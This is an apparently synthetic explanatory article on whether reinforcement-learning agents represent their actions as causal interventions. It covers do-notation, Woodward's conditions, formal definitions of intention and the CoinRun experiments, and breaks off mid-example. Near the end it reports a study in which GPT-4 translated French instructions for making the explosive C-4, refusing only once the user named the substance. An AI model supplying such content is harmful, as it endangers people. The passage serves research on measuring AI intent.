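# Intervention Awareness in Reinforcement-Learning Agents

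## Causal models, interventions and reinforcement learning

Intervention awareness is an agent's ability to treat some of its own actions as interventions, meaning changes it imposes on one part of the world that then affect other parts. The idea comes from research on causal reasoning in animals and people. It has since reached reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error to collect reward. Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, illustrate it with fruit in a tree. An animal that knocks the fruit down with a stick intervenes, while one that climbs up and grabs it only acts, though both end up eating. Torresan and Baltieri hold that current reinforcement-learning agents mostly act, and that they certainly do not regard any of their actions as interventions. Are they right, and what would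 an agent need in order to regard its actions that way? "Awareness" here means only that the agent represents certain actions as interventions and uses that fact, for instance to predict what happens next. It does not imply conscious experience.

### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on its direct causes. In a drawing of the model, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob and the gas supply, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the meat depends on the flame. Each rule describes a separate mechanism, so an intervention can override one rule and leave the rest intact. If the knob is on high but someone intervenes to force the flame to low, the meat comes out rare while the gas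 level stays high, because intervening on a variable changes its effects but not its causes.

A smaller model, which psychologists have tested on rats, has three variables: a light L, a tone T and food F, each either 1 (present) or 0 (absent). The light comes on at random in half of all trials. The tone sounds and food arrives in exactly those trials, so T = L and F = L. The tone does not affect the food.

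Take first an agent that only listens. The expression P(y | x) stands for the probability of y given that one has observed x. Light, tone and food occur together in half of the trials, and the tone sounds in half of the trials, so:

P(F = 1 | T = 1) = P(F = 1 and T = 1) / P(T = 1) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

Hearing the tone makes food certain. Now give the agent a lever that sounds the tone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(T = 1) for setting the tone to 1 from outside, so that its usual cause no longer determines it. To calculate the result, delete the rule T = L, put T = 1 in its place and keep everything else:

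P(F = 1 | do(T = 1)) = P(L = 1) × 1 + P(L = 0) × 0 = 0.5

| Light | Tone | Food | Probability if the agent only listens | Probability if the agent sounds the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| off | off | no | 0.5 | 0 |
| off | on | no | 0 | 0.5 |

The same method works for larger models. Without an intervention, the probability of a whole situation is a product with one factor per variable, here P(L) × P(T | L) × P(F | L). An intervention on the tone removes the factor P(T | L) and leaves the other two unchanged.

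A tone that the agent produces itself is not evidence for or against food, so the agent's probability of food should be what it was before the tone. Torresan and Baltieri write that when a rat produces the tone itself, the light is "likely absent". That is correct only if the light is rare. If the light came on in nine trials out of ten, an agent that had just pressed the lever should still expect food.

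The light in this example is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even if neither affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses a more familiar case, in which air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms. The needle predicts the storm, but turning it by hand does not affect the weather. Observing a cause and setting it lead to the same prediction about its effect when no confounder links the two. Nothing in the model causes the light, so food is certain whether the agent sees the light come on or switches it on. Observing an effect and setting it can lead to different conclusions about its cause, even without a confounder. If the agent hears a tone it did not make, the light must be on, but if it makes the tone itself, the probability that the light is on remains one half.

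An agent cannot, in general, learn all this just by watching. Imagine a second box in which the light triggers the tone and the tone opens the food dispenser, so that F = T. An observer would record the same data from either box, with all three events occurring together or not at all. But in the second box, do(T = 1) makes food certain. The agent could therefore distinguish the boxes by pressing the lever once while the light is off, but not by watching, however long it watched.

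Sometimes watching is enough, provided the observer knows the arrows and can record the confounder. Say the first box has a fault, and the tone also sounds in one out of ten trials in which the light is off. The tone now sounds in 55 per cent of trials and food accompanies it in 50 per cent, so P(F = 1 | T = 1) is about 0.91. The observer can correct this figure by looking at trials with and without the light separately and then weighting each group by how common that state of the light is:

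P(F = 1 | do(T = 1)) = P(F = 1 | T = 1, L = 1) × P(L = 1) + P(F = 1 | T = 1, L = 0) × P(L = 0) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The answer is the same one that using the lever would have given. Without the fault, the observer cannot make this correction, because there are no trials in which the tone sounds in the dark.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into three levels, named after Pearl, that correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. In the original box, without the fault, "How likely is food when the tone is silent?" sounds like a single question but has a different answer at each level.

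In seeing, the agent observes that there is no tone and infers that the light is off, so the probability of food is 0. In doing, the agent silences the tone by cutting the wire to the loudspeaker before the trial. The silence then tells it nothing about the light, so the probability of food is 0.5. In imagining, the agent considers a past trial in which the tone sounded and food came, and works out whether food would have come without the tone. The light must have been on, since the tone sounded. If the light stays on and the tone is set to 0, the rule F = L still gives food, so the probability is 1.

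Questions at the third level are counterfactual, meaning they concern what would have happened if something had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues use driving to illustrate how the second and third levels differ. "Will my car avoid an accident if I brake hard?" is a second-level question about the effect of an action. "Was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" is a third-level question, because the driver must take what actually happened and imagine changing one thing about it. Intervention awareness belongs mostly to the second level. For example, an agent that presses the lever and then expects food with certainty has used P(y | x) where it needed P(y | do(x)).

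### What counts as an intervention

The do notation describes what an intervention changes in a model. It does not settle which events in the world qualify. The philosopher James Woodward proposed an influential test in 2003, and Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, goes through it in detail. An intervention, on this account, is always an intervention on one variable X with respect to another variable Y. Take X to be the tone, Y the food, and the candidate a press of the lever. Woodward sets four conditions:

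1. The press causes the tone.
2. The press takes over the tone completely. While the lever is down, the tone sounds whether the light is on or off.
3. If the press affects the food at all, it does so only by way of the tone. A lever that also jolts the food dispenser fails here.
4. The press is statistically independent of anything else that causes the food by a route that bypasses the tone. Here that means the light.

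The last two conditions exclude mistakes that experimenters make. A patient who swallows a useless drug may recover because of the placebo effect of being treated. The treatment then affects recovery without going through the drug, which violates the third condition. Violations of the fourth are easier to miss. Suppose an agent presses the lever only when it can see that the light is on. Food follows every press, although the tone contributes nothing. This violates the fourth condition even if the agent chose each press freely, because its choices depend on the light.

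Philosophers call an intervention "surgical" when it changes its target and affects other variables only through that target. Real manipulations are often messier, and Woodward later dropped the second condition for soft interventions, which influence a variable without cutting it off from its other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models gives the example of regular cash payments to people on parole, made to test whether a higher income reduces reoffending. The payments raise income, but savings, job training and family help still affect income.

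A well-known objection is that every one of Woodward's conditions mentions causes or depends on knowing them, so nobody can apply the test without some causal knowledge. Michael Baumgartner, whose criticism Strandin reports, turned this into a regress. To check that the lever causes the tone, one would first have to intervene on the lever, then check that intervention, and so on. Strandin concludes that Woodward's account cannot explain what causation is, but that part of it survives as a theory of intervention. That is the part that matters for intervention awareness. Because of the regress, though, an agent must assume or already know something about how its actions connect to the world before it can work out which of them are interventions.

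None of the four conditions requires an agent. Wind that shakes a branch can be an intervention on the branch's movement with respect to the fall of the fruit, as long as the other conditions hold and the gust doesn't also knock the fruit off directly, which would violate the third. Scientists rely on such events in natural experiments. A deliberate manipulation can also fail the conditions, and how many everyday actions meet them is disputed. When Torresan and Baltieri say that an animal with a stick is intervening, they add to the causal definition that the animal intentionally changes one thing to get another. Roboticists also use "intervention" for a human taking over a robot's controls, which is not the sense meant here.

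### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent and an environment. At each step the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. In the harder "partially observable" version, the agent observes the state only incompletely and must infer the rest from its past observations and actions.

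A value function, V(s), gives the expected total discounted reward from state s onward under the agent's policy. Q(s, a) gives the same quantity for taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. Suppose such an agent is in the first box, where food has a reward of 1, walking to the food tray has a reward of −0.6, and the trial ends at the tray. After a tone that came from the light, walking to the tray has a Q of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. After a tone that the agent made without knowing the state of the light, it has a Q of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Staying put is worth 0, so the best policy is to walk in the first case and stay in the second. The agent can follow this policy only if its state representation distinguishes the two cases. If it registers only "tone sounding", it assigns walking the same Q in both.

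A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function directly from experience, without learning to predict how the environment will change. It would learn that walking after its own tone isn't worthwhile by doing it many times. A model-based agent also learns an estimate of the environment's dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), and uses it to plan by predicting where different actions would lead. If the estimate is right, the agent could avoid the wasted walks.

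A dynamics model can predict well without being a good causal model. Torresan and Baltieri describe an agent that has learned to get through a glass door by pressing a red button while standing on hexagonal floor tiles. Its model may predict well in that building even if it wrongly includes the colour of the button and the shape of the tiles among the causes of the door opening.

The source of the agent's experience also matters. In online learning, the agent tries its policy in the environment and observes the results. In off-policy learning, as Bareinboim and colleagues use the term, it learns from records of how some other policy or agent behaved. Those records can be confounded. If the other agent pressed the lever only when it saw the light, and the records omit the light, pressing the lever will look like a reliable way to get food.

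Some reinforcement-learning agents are embodied, meaning they perceive and move through a physical or simulated body. A program that plays Go is not embodied, and its actions are the moves of the game. An embodied agent's lowest-level outputs are motor commands, such as a torque at a joint or a step forward. It has no single command for sounding the tone, so it must issue a long series of commands that bring an arm down on a lever. Each of those commands is an action a in P(s′ | s, a), whereas the variable T in do(T = 1) represents the tone.

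## What separates intervening from acting

For Torresan and Baltieri, an agent acts if it appreciates the consequences of movements such as walking, reaching or gripping. An animal that climbs a tree to reach fruit, for example, understands what its movements lead to, at least in a practical way. An intervention is an action in which the agent also intentionally changes some aspect of its surroundings and uses an "existing or induced causal relationship" to get an effect it wants, so many actions are not interventions.

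This definition has five parts, and an animal that hits a branch with a stick to get fruit satisfies all of them. Swinging the stick is the movement, and the shaking of the branch is the change in the surroundings. The causal relationship is that shaking loosens the fruit. Fruit on the ground is the wanted effect, and the animal swung in order to get it, which is the intention. In this example, the causal relationship existed before the animal acted. An induced relationship is presumably one the agent sets up itself, for example by tying a cord to a branch so that pulling the cord shakes it.

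Other cases lack at least one of the parts, or arguably do:

| Case | Movement | Change outside the body | Agent uses a causal relationship | Wanted effect | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a branch with a stick | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Climbing up and grabbing the fruit | yes | yes | disputable | yes | yes |
| Bumping a branch by accident, so that fruit falls | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
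| Leaving a door open so that the wind cools a room | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Only imagining a swing of the stick | imagined | imagined | imagined | yes | disputable |
| Swinging the stick out of habit | yes | yes | disputable | yes | disputable |
| A thermostat turning on the heating | yes | yes | yes | disputable | disputable |

### Hard cases

Grabbing is harder to exclude than it looks, because the definition, read literally, might count it as an intervention. When an animal grabs a fruit, it changes the fruit's position, which is an aspect of the environment, and it does so on purpose, in order to eat the fruit.

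Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, offers a way to distinguish intervening from acting. Woodward writes that the idea of an intervention depends on a contrast between affecting something directly and affecting it only through something else. For example, a hand can move a piece of fruit directly, while a stick can move it by moving the branch.

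Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the model. Woodward calls X a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed. If the only variables are whether the arm pulls and whether the fruit is off the tree, pulling is a direct cause, because it takes the fruit off the tree. If we add whether the stem is whole or broken, pulling is no longer a direct cause, because it can't get the fruit off while the stem is held whole. The arm now affects the fruit only through the stem, and picking a fruit looks as much like an intervention as knocking it down.

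What counts as part of the body can also change. According to *Tool Use and Causal Cognition* (McCormack, Hoerl and Butterfill, 2011), psychologists commonly define a tool as an extension of the body that lets a limb do more. If the stick is a longer arm, then poking the fruit directly with it is just grabbing from farther away. Hitting the branch would still be an intervention, because the branch is not part of the animal.

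The boundary between intervening and acting is sharp once someone has listed the variables and said where the body ends, because there either is or isn't a chain that leaves the body, passes through one thing outside it and reaches another. But people can reasonably disagree about the list. If the question is what the agent is aware of, the relevant list is presumably the things the agent itself tells apart.

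An animal that accidentally bumps a branch while climbing and knocks down fruit has moved, changed its surroundings and got something it wanted. But it didn't intend the change or use the link between shaking the branch and fruit falling. The bump may still be an intervention in the purely causal sense, as a gust of wind may be. Conversely, a deliberate change can fail the causal conditions, as with the agent that presses its lever only when it sees the light.

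Deliberately doing nothing is more puzzling. Formal models of choice usually treat it as one of the available actions. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) does so for the trolley problem. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. The variable A is 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 otherwise, and the five die exactly when A = 0. Leaving the lever alone is thus a choice that has effects and that someone could make intentionally.

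Not every deliberate omission is an intervention, because intervening requires control over a variable. Movement is the usual way to get that control, but it isn't necessary. Someone who holds a door open against the wind may not move at all, yet they set the door's position from outside, so the wind no longer determines it. Someone who simply leaves a door open has not intervened, because the wind can still move it.

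Torresan and Baltieri also say that interventions are actions "whether realised or only imagined". They probably mean that an agent can represent an intervention and work out its result without carrying it out, since imagining an action changes nothing outside the agent. For Woodward, whether X causes Y depends on what would happen under possible interventions, including ones that nobody performs. His everyday example is a child who wants clean fingers and picks a pencil after working out what a pen would do. An imagined intervention would be good evidence of awareness if one could detect it, because an agent can hardly imagine intervening without representing the action as an intervention, though it can swing a stick without doing so.

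The remaining case is habit, such as an animal that has knocked down fruit so often that it now swings by routine whenever it sees some. On the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) points out that this account doesn't require planning, so a habit could qualify. The paper also acknowledges that "belief" may be too strong a word for an agent that has no model of its world. Even if the animal intends the fruit to fall, it may never have registered the shaking branch as a separate thing that it brings about.

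### Fused and separated representations

James Woodward's later work, *A Philosopher Looks at Tool Use and Causal Understanding* (2011), distinguishes fused from separated representations, and Torresan and Baltieri build on this distinction. In a fused representation, which they also call an implicit model, the action and its outcome form a single unit, such as "press the button, get food." In a separated representation, or explicit model, the agent distinguishes the means from the end, and the steps between them from each other.

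Their example is a food dispenser with something stuck in it. To see what difference the representation makes, suppose that a button B runs a mechanism M, which pushes food down a chute. The chute K is either clear (1) or blocked (0), and food F arrives only if the mechanism runs and the chute is clear:

M = B

F = M × K

If the chute is blocked on one day in twenty, an agent with a fused representation learns only that P(F = 1 | B = 1) = 0.95. That is enough on most days. When no food comes, the agent can press again or lower its estimate, but it can't plan to clear the chute, because its representation doesn't include one.

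An agent with a separated representation can infer that the chute is blocked (K = 0), because it pressed the button and heard the mechanism run but no food came. It can also predict that pressing the button with the chute clear will produce food, since P(F = 1 | do(B = 1), do(K = 1)) = 1. It therefore clears the chute and presses again. This is a very clear case of intervening, because the obstruction isn't food and removing it is useful only because the dispenser can then deliver food.

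Separating the steps also reveals effects that are not visible in a single number. Woodward discusses a textbook case in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. If the two effects cancel exactly, the pills make no difference overall. Someone who knew only the overall relationship would conclude that pills and thrombosis are unrelated, and would be wrong about any woman who could not become pregnant.

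Unlike the causal boundary, explicitness is a matter of degree. An agent might represent the chute but not the mechanism, or know that the chute matters without knowing what can block it. Torresan and Baltieri suggest judging explicitness by how flexibly an agent uses what it has learned. An animal that has learned to rake a coconut out of a pond might use the rake to get another down from a palm tree, or find another long object if the rake is missing. It might even use the rake to chase away rivals, which is the most demanding use because it depends on different properties of the rake.

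Flexible behavior does not prove understanding, however. McCormack and colleagues describe an argument by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke that even ingenious tool use might rest on rules of the form "when C holds, to get G, do A". A rule can mention properties of objects, and an agent can combine several rules to solve a new problem. An agent could operate the dispenser with two rules, "when something is in the chute, take it out" and "when the chute is empty, press the button". It would behave just like an agent that understood the dispenser until it met a fault that its rules did not cover.

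To go beyond such rules, Peacocke requires an agent to meet two conditions. It must act partly because it believes that it won't get the result otherwise, and it must believe that there is some explanation of why the action works, in terms of properties such as weight and force. One sign would be surprise on discovering that the mechanism was different from what it had assumed. Woodward requires less, counting knowledge of what makes a difference to what as causal knowledge, even if the agent has no idea of the mechanics.

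The weaker requirement seems better for defining an intervention. John Campbell, another contributor to the same volume, describes someone who has learned that a gadget opens the curtains but has no idea how. This person can surely use the gadget to open the curtains to let in light, and can see that opening them by hand would work just as well, so they have separated the means from the end without understanding the mechanism.

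Some evidence suggests that routine and reasoning are different capacities in people. Goldenberg, whose work McCormack and colleagues summarise, distinguishes knowledge of how people normally handle a particular tool from the ability to work out what an object could do. Some patients with brain damage keep some of their knowledge of familiar tools but cannot see how to use an unfamiliar one, while others have the opposite pattern. Some of the most severely impaired try to cut bread by pressing the knife into it without sawing.

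But the two capacities also support each other. Greif and Needham, in the same volume, argue that children learn which properties of a tool matter by repeating the same action with it many times. A habit may therefore coexist with a separated representation that the agent isn't using at the moment. A carpenter who hammers without thinking can still switch to a stone when the hammer breaks. A single routine swing is not enough to tell what the animal with the stick represents.

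### When a change is intentional

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives "intentional" a more exact meaning than ordinary usage does, based on the agent's choices. Roughly, an agent intended its action to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good had the same outcome been guaranteed under it. In the paper's simplest example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends her watering to make them grow.

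To apply this to the stick, give the animal some numbers. Fruit is worth 10, a swing costs 1, and resting costs nothing. A swing always shakes the branch, shaking always brings down the fruit, and it also brings down an old bird's nest that the animal doesn't care about. Swinging is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 and resting is worth 0. Now guarantee one outcome at a time while the animal rests, and let everything that depends on that outcome follow as usual:

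| Guaranteed while the animal rests | Value of resting | Value of swinging | Did the animal intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 9 | |
| the fruit falls | 10 | 9 | yes |
| the branch shakes | 10 | 9 | yes |
| the nest falls | 0 | 9 | no |

If the animal were sure to get the fruit anyway, it would have no reason to swing. It would also have no reason to swing if the branch were sure to shake by itself, because the shaking would drop the fruit. The animal therefore intends both the means, shaking the branch, and the end, getting the fruit. If the nest were sure to fall anyway, the animal would still be hungry and would still swing, so the fall of the nest is a side effect.

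Ward and colleagues add two refinements to their definition. An agent may have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Suppose the branch holds two fruits worth 5 each. Guaranteeing one of them makes resting worth 5, which is still less than 9, but guaranteeing both makes it worth 10. The definition therefore allows an intended outcome to be part of a larger set, as long as no smaller part of that set would be enough. The animal intends both fruits to fall, but it doesn't intend the nest to fall, because guaranteeing the two fruits is enough without it.

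The other refinement concerns luck. Suppose that a gust brings down the single fruit in one trial out of ten, whatever the animal does. Resting is then worth 1 on average. Guaranteeing the fruit only in the trials without a gust raises the average to 10, so there is no need to guarantee it in the others. The animal therefore intentionally causes the fruit to fall only when there is no gust, even if it is also swinging its stick when a gust comes.

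In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ some policy it could have followed instead. Let Y be a set of variables that includes the outcome in question, and W the circumstances in which to guarantee them. The agent intends the outcome if some choice of π̂, Y and W satisfies

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y set in W to the values π would have produced]

and no smaller Y or W would do. E[U] is the expected utility, that is, the average value of the results to the agent. For the stick and the single fruit, the inequality reads 9 ≤ 10.

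The definition builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who use almost the same comparison to define which variables an agent intends to affect. They also say that an agent intends an action itself if it had at least one alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. Someone with epilepsy does not intend a seizure, for example, because they have no alternative. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) likewise requires that the agent could have done something else.

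Ward and colleagues differ from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner on which outcome of a variable the agent intends. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore require the intended outcome to be the best one possible. They concede that this can sound odd, since it implies that a person who buys a lottery ticket intends to win five million dollars, rather than just hoping to. Ward and colleagues object that the best outcome may be one the agent can't influence. Their example is a program that recommends videos and profits most when the user falls asleep with the app still running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, which the program did nothing to bring about. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it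 intends the user to watch only when its recommendation causes them to keep watching.

All these calculations use the agent's own model of the world. Philosophers have long discussed the case of Louis, who is driving to kill his uncle. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but didn't intend to cause it in this way, because in his model the pedestrian was someone else. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model and the outcome lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the agent's utility.

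An animal with the fused representation, which links the swing directly to the fruit, can intend the fruit to fall but not the branch to shake, because its model doesn't contain a branch.

However, the requirement of intention does not distinguish using the stick from climbing. Suppose climbing reduces the animal's reward by 3, so that climbing and grabbing the fruit yields 7. If the fruit were guaranteed to end up in the animal's hand while it rested, resting would yield 10. Getting the fruit into its hand by climbing is therefore just as intentional as knocking it down. The requirement excludes accidents and side effects. Climbing doesn't count as intervening because it has no intermediate step outside the body.

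Together, the two requirements give a fairly exact condition for intervening. The agent's own model must contain a path from its decision to one thing outside its body, then to another, and then to something it values. The agent must also intend both steps.

### Objections to the definition

Many people would say that an agent intends whatever it knows its action is bound to cause. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) examines an example from English law in which the owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. The owner values the payout at 100 and the alternative, a shopping trip, at 1. Planting the bomb would still be better by 99 if the passengers were certain to die anyway, so under a counterfactual test the owner does not intend to kill them. English courts can still convict the owner of murder, because a jury may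 infer intention when death was virtually certain and the defendant knew it.

Ashton addresses this with a separate definition of "oblique" intent, which covers side effects whose probability exceeds some threshold, given either the action or the success of the plan. The condition on success matters if the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, because the deaths are then unlikely overall but certain if the owner gets the money.

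Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers only direct intent, in which the agent wants the outcome either for its own sake or as a means. This narrower sense is the right one for intervening. An animal that merely knows the nest will fall isn't using it to get fruit. Research on rational agents has long held that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect, as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains.

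The answer also depends on which alternatives one considers, which is a more awkward problem. If the animal's only alternative to swinging is to climb, guaranteeing the fruit still leaves climbing worth 7 and swinging worth 9, since climbing would have produced the fruit anyway. Relative to climbing, the animal intends to save effort. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same pattern in a person choosing between two jobs with equal pay, and argue that there is often a natural default for comparison, such as doing nothing. That seems reasonable for the animal, but if an agent chooses to do nothing, its choice has to be compared with something else.

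The choice of variables also affects which outcomes count as intended. Suppose the animal enjoys shaking branches as much as it values the fruit. A swing is now worth 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. Guaranteeing only the fruit makes resting worth 10, which is less than swinging. Guaranteeing the shaking makes resting worth 20, because the shaking provides both the fun and the fruit. The fruit is then superfluous in any set that includes the shaking, so by the definition the animal doesn't intend the fruit to fall. That can't be right, since the fruit alone would have been reason enough to swing.

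Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe this flaw in their own definition, using a student who wants both good grades and the job that good grades will bring. Ward and colleagues keep the rule that no smaller set may suffice, so their definition has the same flaw. Adding a variable for the enjoyment itself, separate from the shaking that produces it, fixes this. Resting is then as good as swinging only if both the enjoyment and the fruit are guaranteed, so the animal intends both.

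That repair is consistent with the view of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who accept that intention depends on the model and suggest how to choose one. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, a bystander who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the bystander intends to kill him. They suggest using the single variable for someone who cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him. The model's variables should be the ones the agent itself can tell apart, and that ability also determines whether its representation is fused.

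Ashton also worries that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition needs a utility for every combination of variables, even nonsensical ones such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded. The definition also assumes that the agent maximises its utility, which real agents often don't. The first requirement is harmless for fruit, which does sometimes fall by itself. But researchers rarely know the utilities of an animal or a machine.

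Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the agent changes its policy when the world is changed so that the outcome happens anyway. They prove that this version gives the same answer as the original if the agent would choose optimally after every such change and departs from its baseline policy only for a strictly better result.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, one agent always found the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, changed course when the coin was in front of it, and Ward and colleagues conclude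 that it intended to get the coin. They did not check every possible combination of outcomes, which would have been infeasible.

The behavioural test can go wrong when guaranteeing an outcome also gives the agent new information. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the refusal means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, much as Louis hadn't connected the pedestrian with his uncle. Or the new wording may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case the original teaching may have been intentional.

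The same kind of error could occur in experiments with animals. A fruit that crashes down unexpectedly might scare the animal off, and an experimenter who saw the animal leave without swinging might take this as proof that it had wanted the fruit. Varying the circumstances helps. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which measures intention differently, proposes generating scenarios close to the one that actually happened, and adding more until there is enough evidence or the search reaches a set limit.

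Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that the behavioural version may attribute intent to any system that adapts to changes, and say that it is more appropriate the more closely the system resembles a rational agent. For example, a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever it reads less than 20 degrees leaves the heating off when the room is warm, which looks like adaptation. But if the room is at 17 degrees and is certain to warm up soon because someone has just lit a stove, the thermostat still turns the heating on, while a person who knew about the stove would leave the heating off. The thermostat's rule, which is its policy, is the same in both situations, and only the temperature reading differs. On a strict interpretation of the test, the thermostat therefore does not intend to warm the room.

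The same strictness creates a difficulty for CoinRun, because a trained agent also has a single fixed policy once its network stops changing, and only its observations vary. One could instead apply the test to whatever produced the policy. Training in a different environment yields a different agent, and an engineer whose building was always warm would not have installed a thermostat. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes this approach and assesses intent at the level of design. It counts an outcome as intentional if causing that outcome is the reason for the algorithm's structure. By that standard the warm room is intentional, but the intention may be entirely the engineer's.

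## Why an observer may see an intervention where the agent sees none

A thermostat's intention may belong entirely to its engineer, and a causal model may likewise belong entirely to whoever is watching. Suppose a robot arm swings a stick at a branch and fruit falls. An onlooker says that the robot intervened on the branch. The onlooker may be right, yet the remark may tell us almost nothing about the robot. The argument goes like this:

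1. To call a movement an intervention on X, someone needs a set of variables that includes X, a causal model over those variables, and a rule for which movements count as which changes in the model.
2. An observer can supply all three.
3. The resulting description can be correct whatever goes on inside the agent.
4. An agent is aware of intervening only if it has variables, a model and a rule of its own, and uses them.
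5. Therefore, a correct description of a movement as an intervention does not show that the agent is aware of intervening.

The description can be correct regardless of the agent. For example, the robot's controller could be a long table that lists a set of joint torques for each possible camera image. The onlooker has two variables, whether the branch shakes (S) and whether the fruit falls (F), and the model F = S. The onlooker counts any series of torques that brings the stick hard against the branch as do(S = 1). With this model and rule, the onlooker can correctly predict that fruit will fall after each swing, even though the table contains only images and torques and has no entry for the branch.

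This description doesn't prove that the robot lacks awareness, since it would also fit a person with a stick. Under Woodward's conditions for an intervention, a gust of wind can intervene on a branch without having a model of it.

### The view from outside and the view from inside

Pearl (2013), in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, distinguishes two ways of treating the same behaviour. To an observer, it is an act, the result of the person's beliefs, dispositions and circumstances. Others can predict it and use it as evidence about what led to it. To the person still deciding, it is an action, an option whose consequences they are weighing. It isn't evidence of anything until the person carries it out and it becomes an act.

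A firing squad illustrates the difference. The captain signals only if the court orders the execution, and riflemen A and B shoot only if the captain signals. Someone who sees A shoot can infer that the captain signalled and that B also shot. Here A's shot is an act. Now suppose the captain has given no signal and A considers shooting anyway. A's shot would kill the prisoner, but B would not shoot. We reach this conclusion by applying do(x) to A's shot.

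An observer can do both calculations. An economist might use inflation figures to explain a central bank's last decision, and then ask what would happen if the bank did something else next month. Writing do(x) for a movement therefore reflects the observer's question, and doesn't show that the agent asked the same question or any other.

An agent that compares the Q-values of its options weighs them in a minimal sense. But if those options are motor commands, the comparison gives it at most an inside view of applying a torque, and only the observer has picked out the shaking of the branch.

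Torresan and Baltieri borrow a related distinction from Bruineberg and colleagues, between inference with a model and inference within a model. A psychologist who fits a causal model to a rat's choices makes inferences with a model, using variables the psychologist chose. The rat would make inferences within a model if its own learning and choices relied on one. Torresan and Baltieri complain that most Bayesian research on causal cognition makes inferences with a model. It starts from variables a scientist has postulated, so it cannot explain how an animal might arrive at a causal view of the world from its own experience.

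A good fit doesn't show which kind of inference is happening. For example, planets follow Newton's equations closely without solving them. Because the two distinctions are independent, an observer can even write down the inside view for an agent by listing its options and calculating the effect of each with a model the agent doesn't have.

Some features that make a movement an intervention are also visible only from outside. Ortega (2014) models the inside and outside of a subject as two players in a game with imperfect information. According to *Measure-Theoretic Causality*, a robot playing such a game has no access to the other player's private information, so its actions cannot depend on that information and have essentially the same statistical independence as interventions. An outsider who knows how the game works can establish this independence, but it holds whether or not the robot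 knows about it.

### Matching actions to interventions

The observer's rule for which movements count as which changes is harder to supply than it looks. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) examines such rules mathematically. It uses "action" for anything someone does in the world, "intervention" for an operation inside a mathematical model, and "interpretation" for the rule that connects the two.

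The argument begins with an invented conversation in which Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and is sure they have no hidden common cause. Both have a mean of 0. A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. Omar doesn't know whether A causes B or B causes A, and the data fit both.

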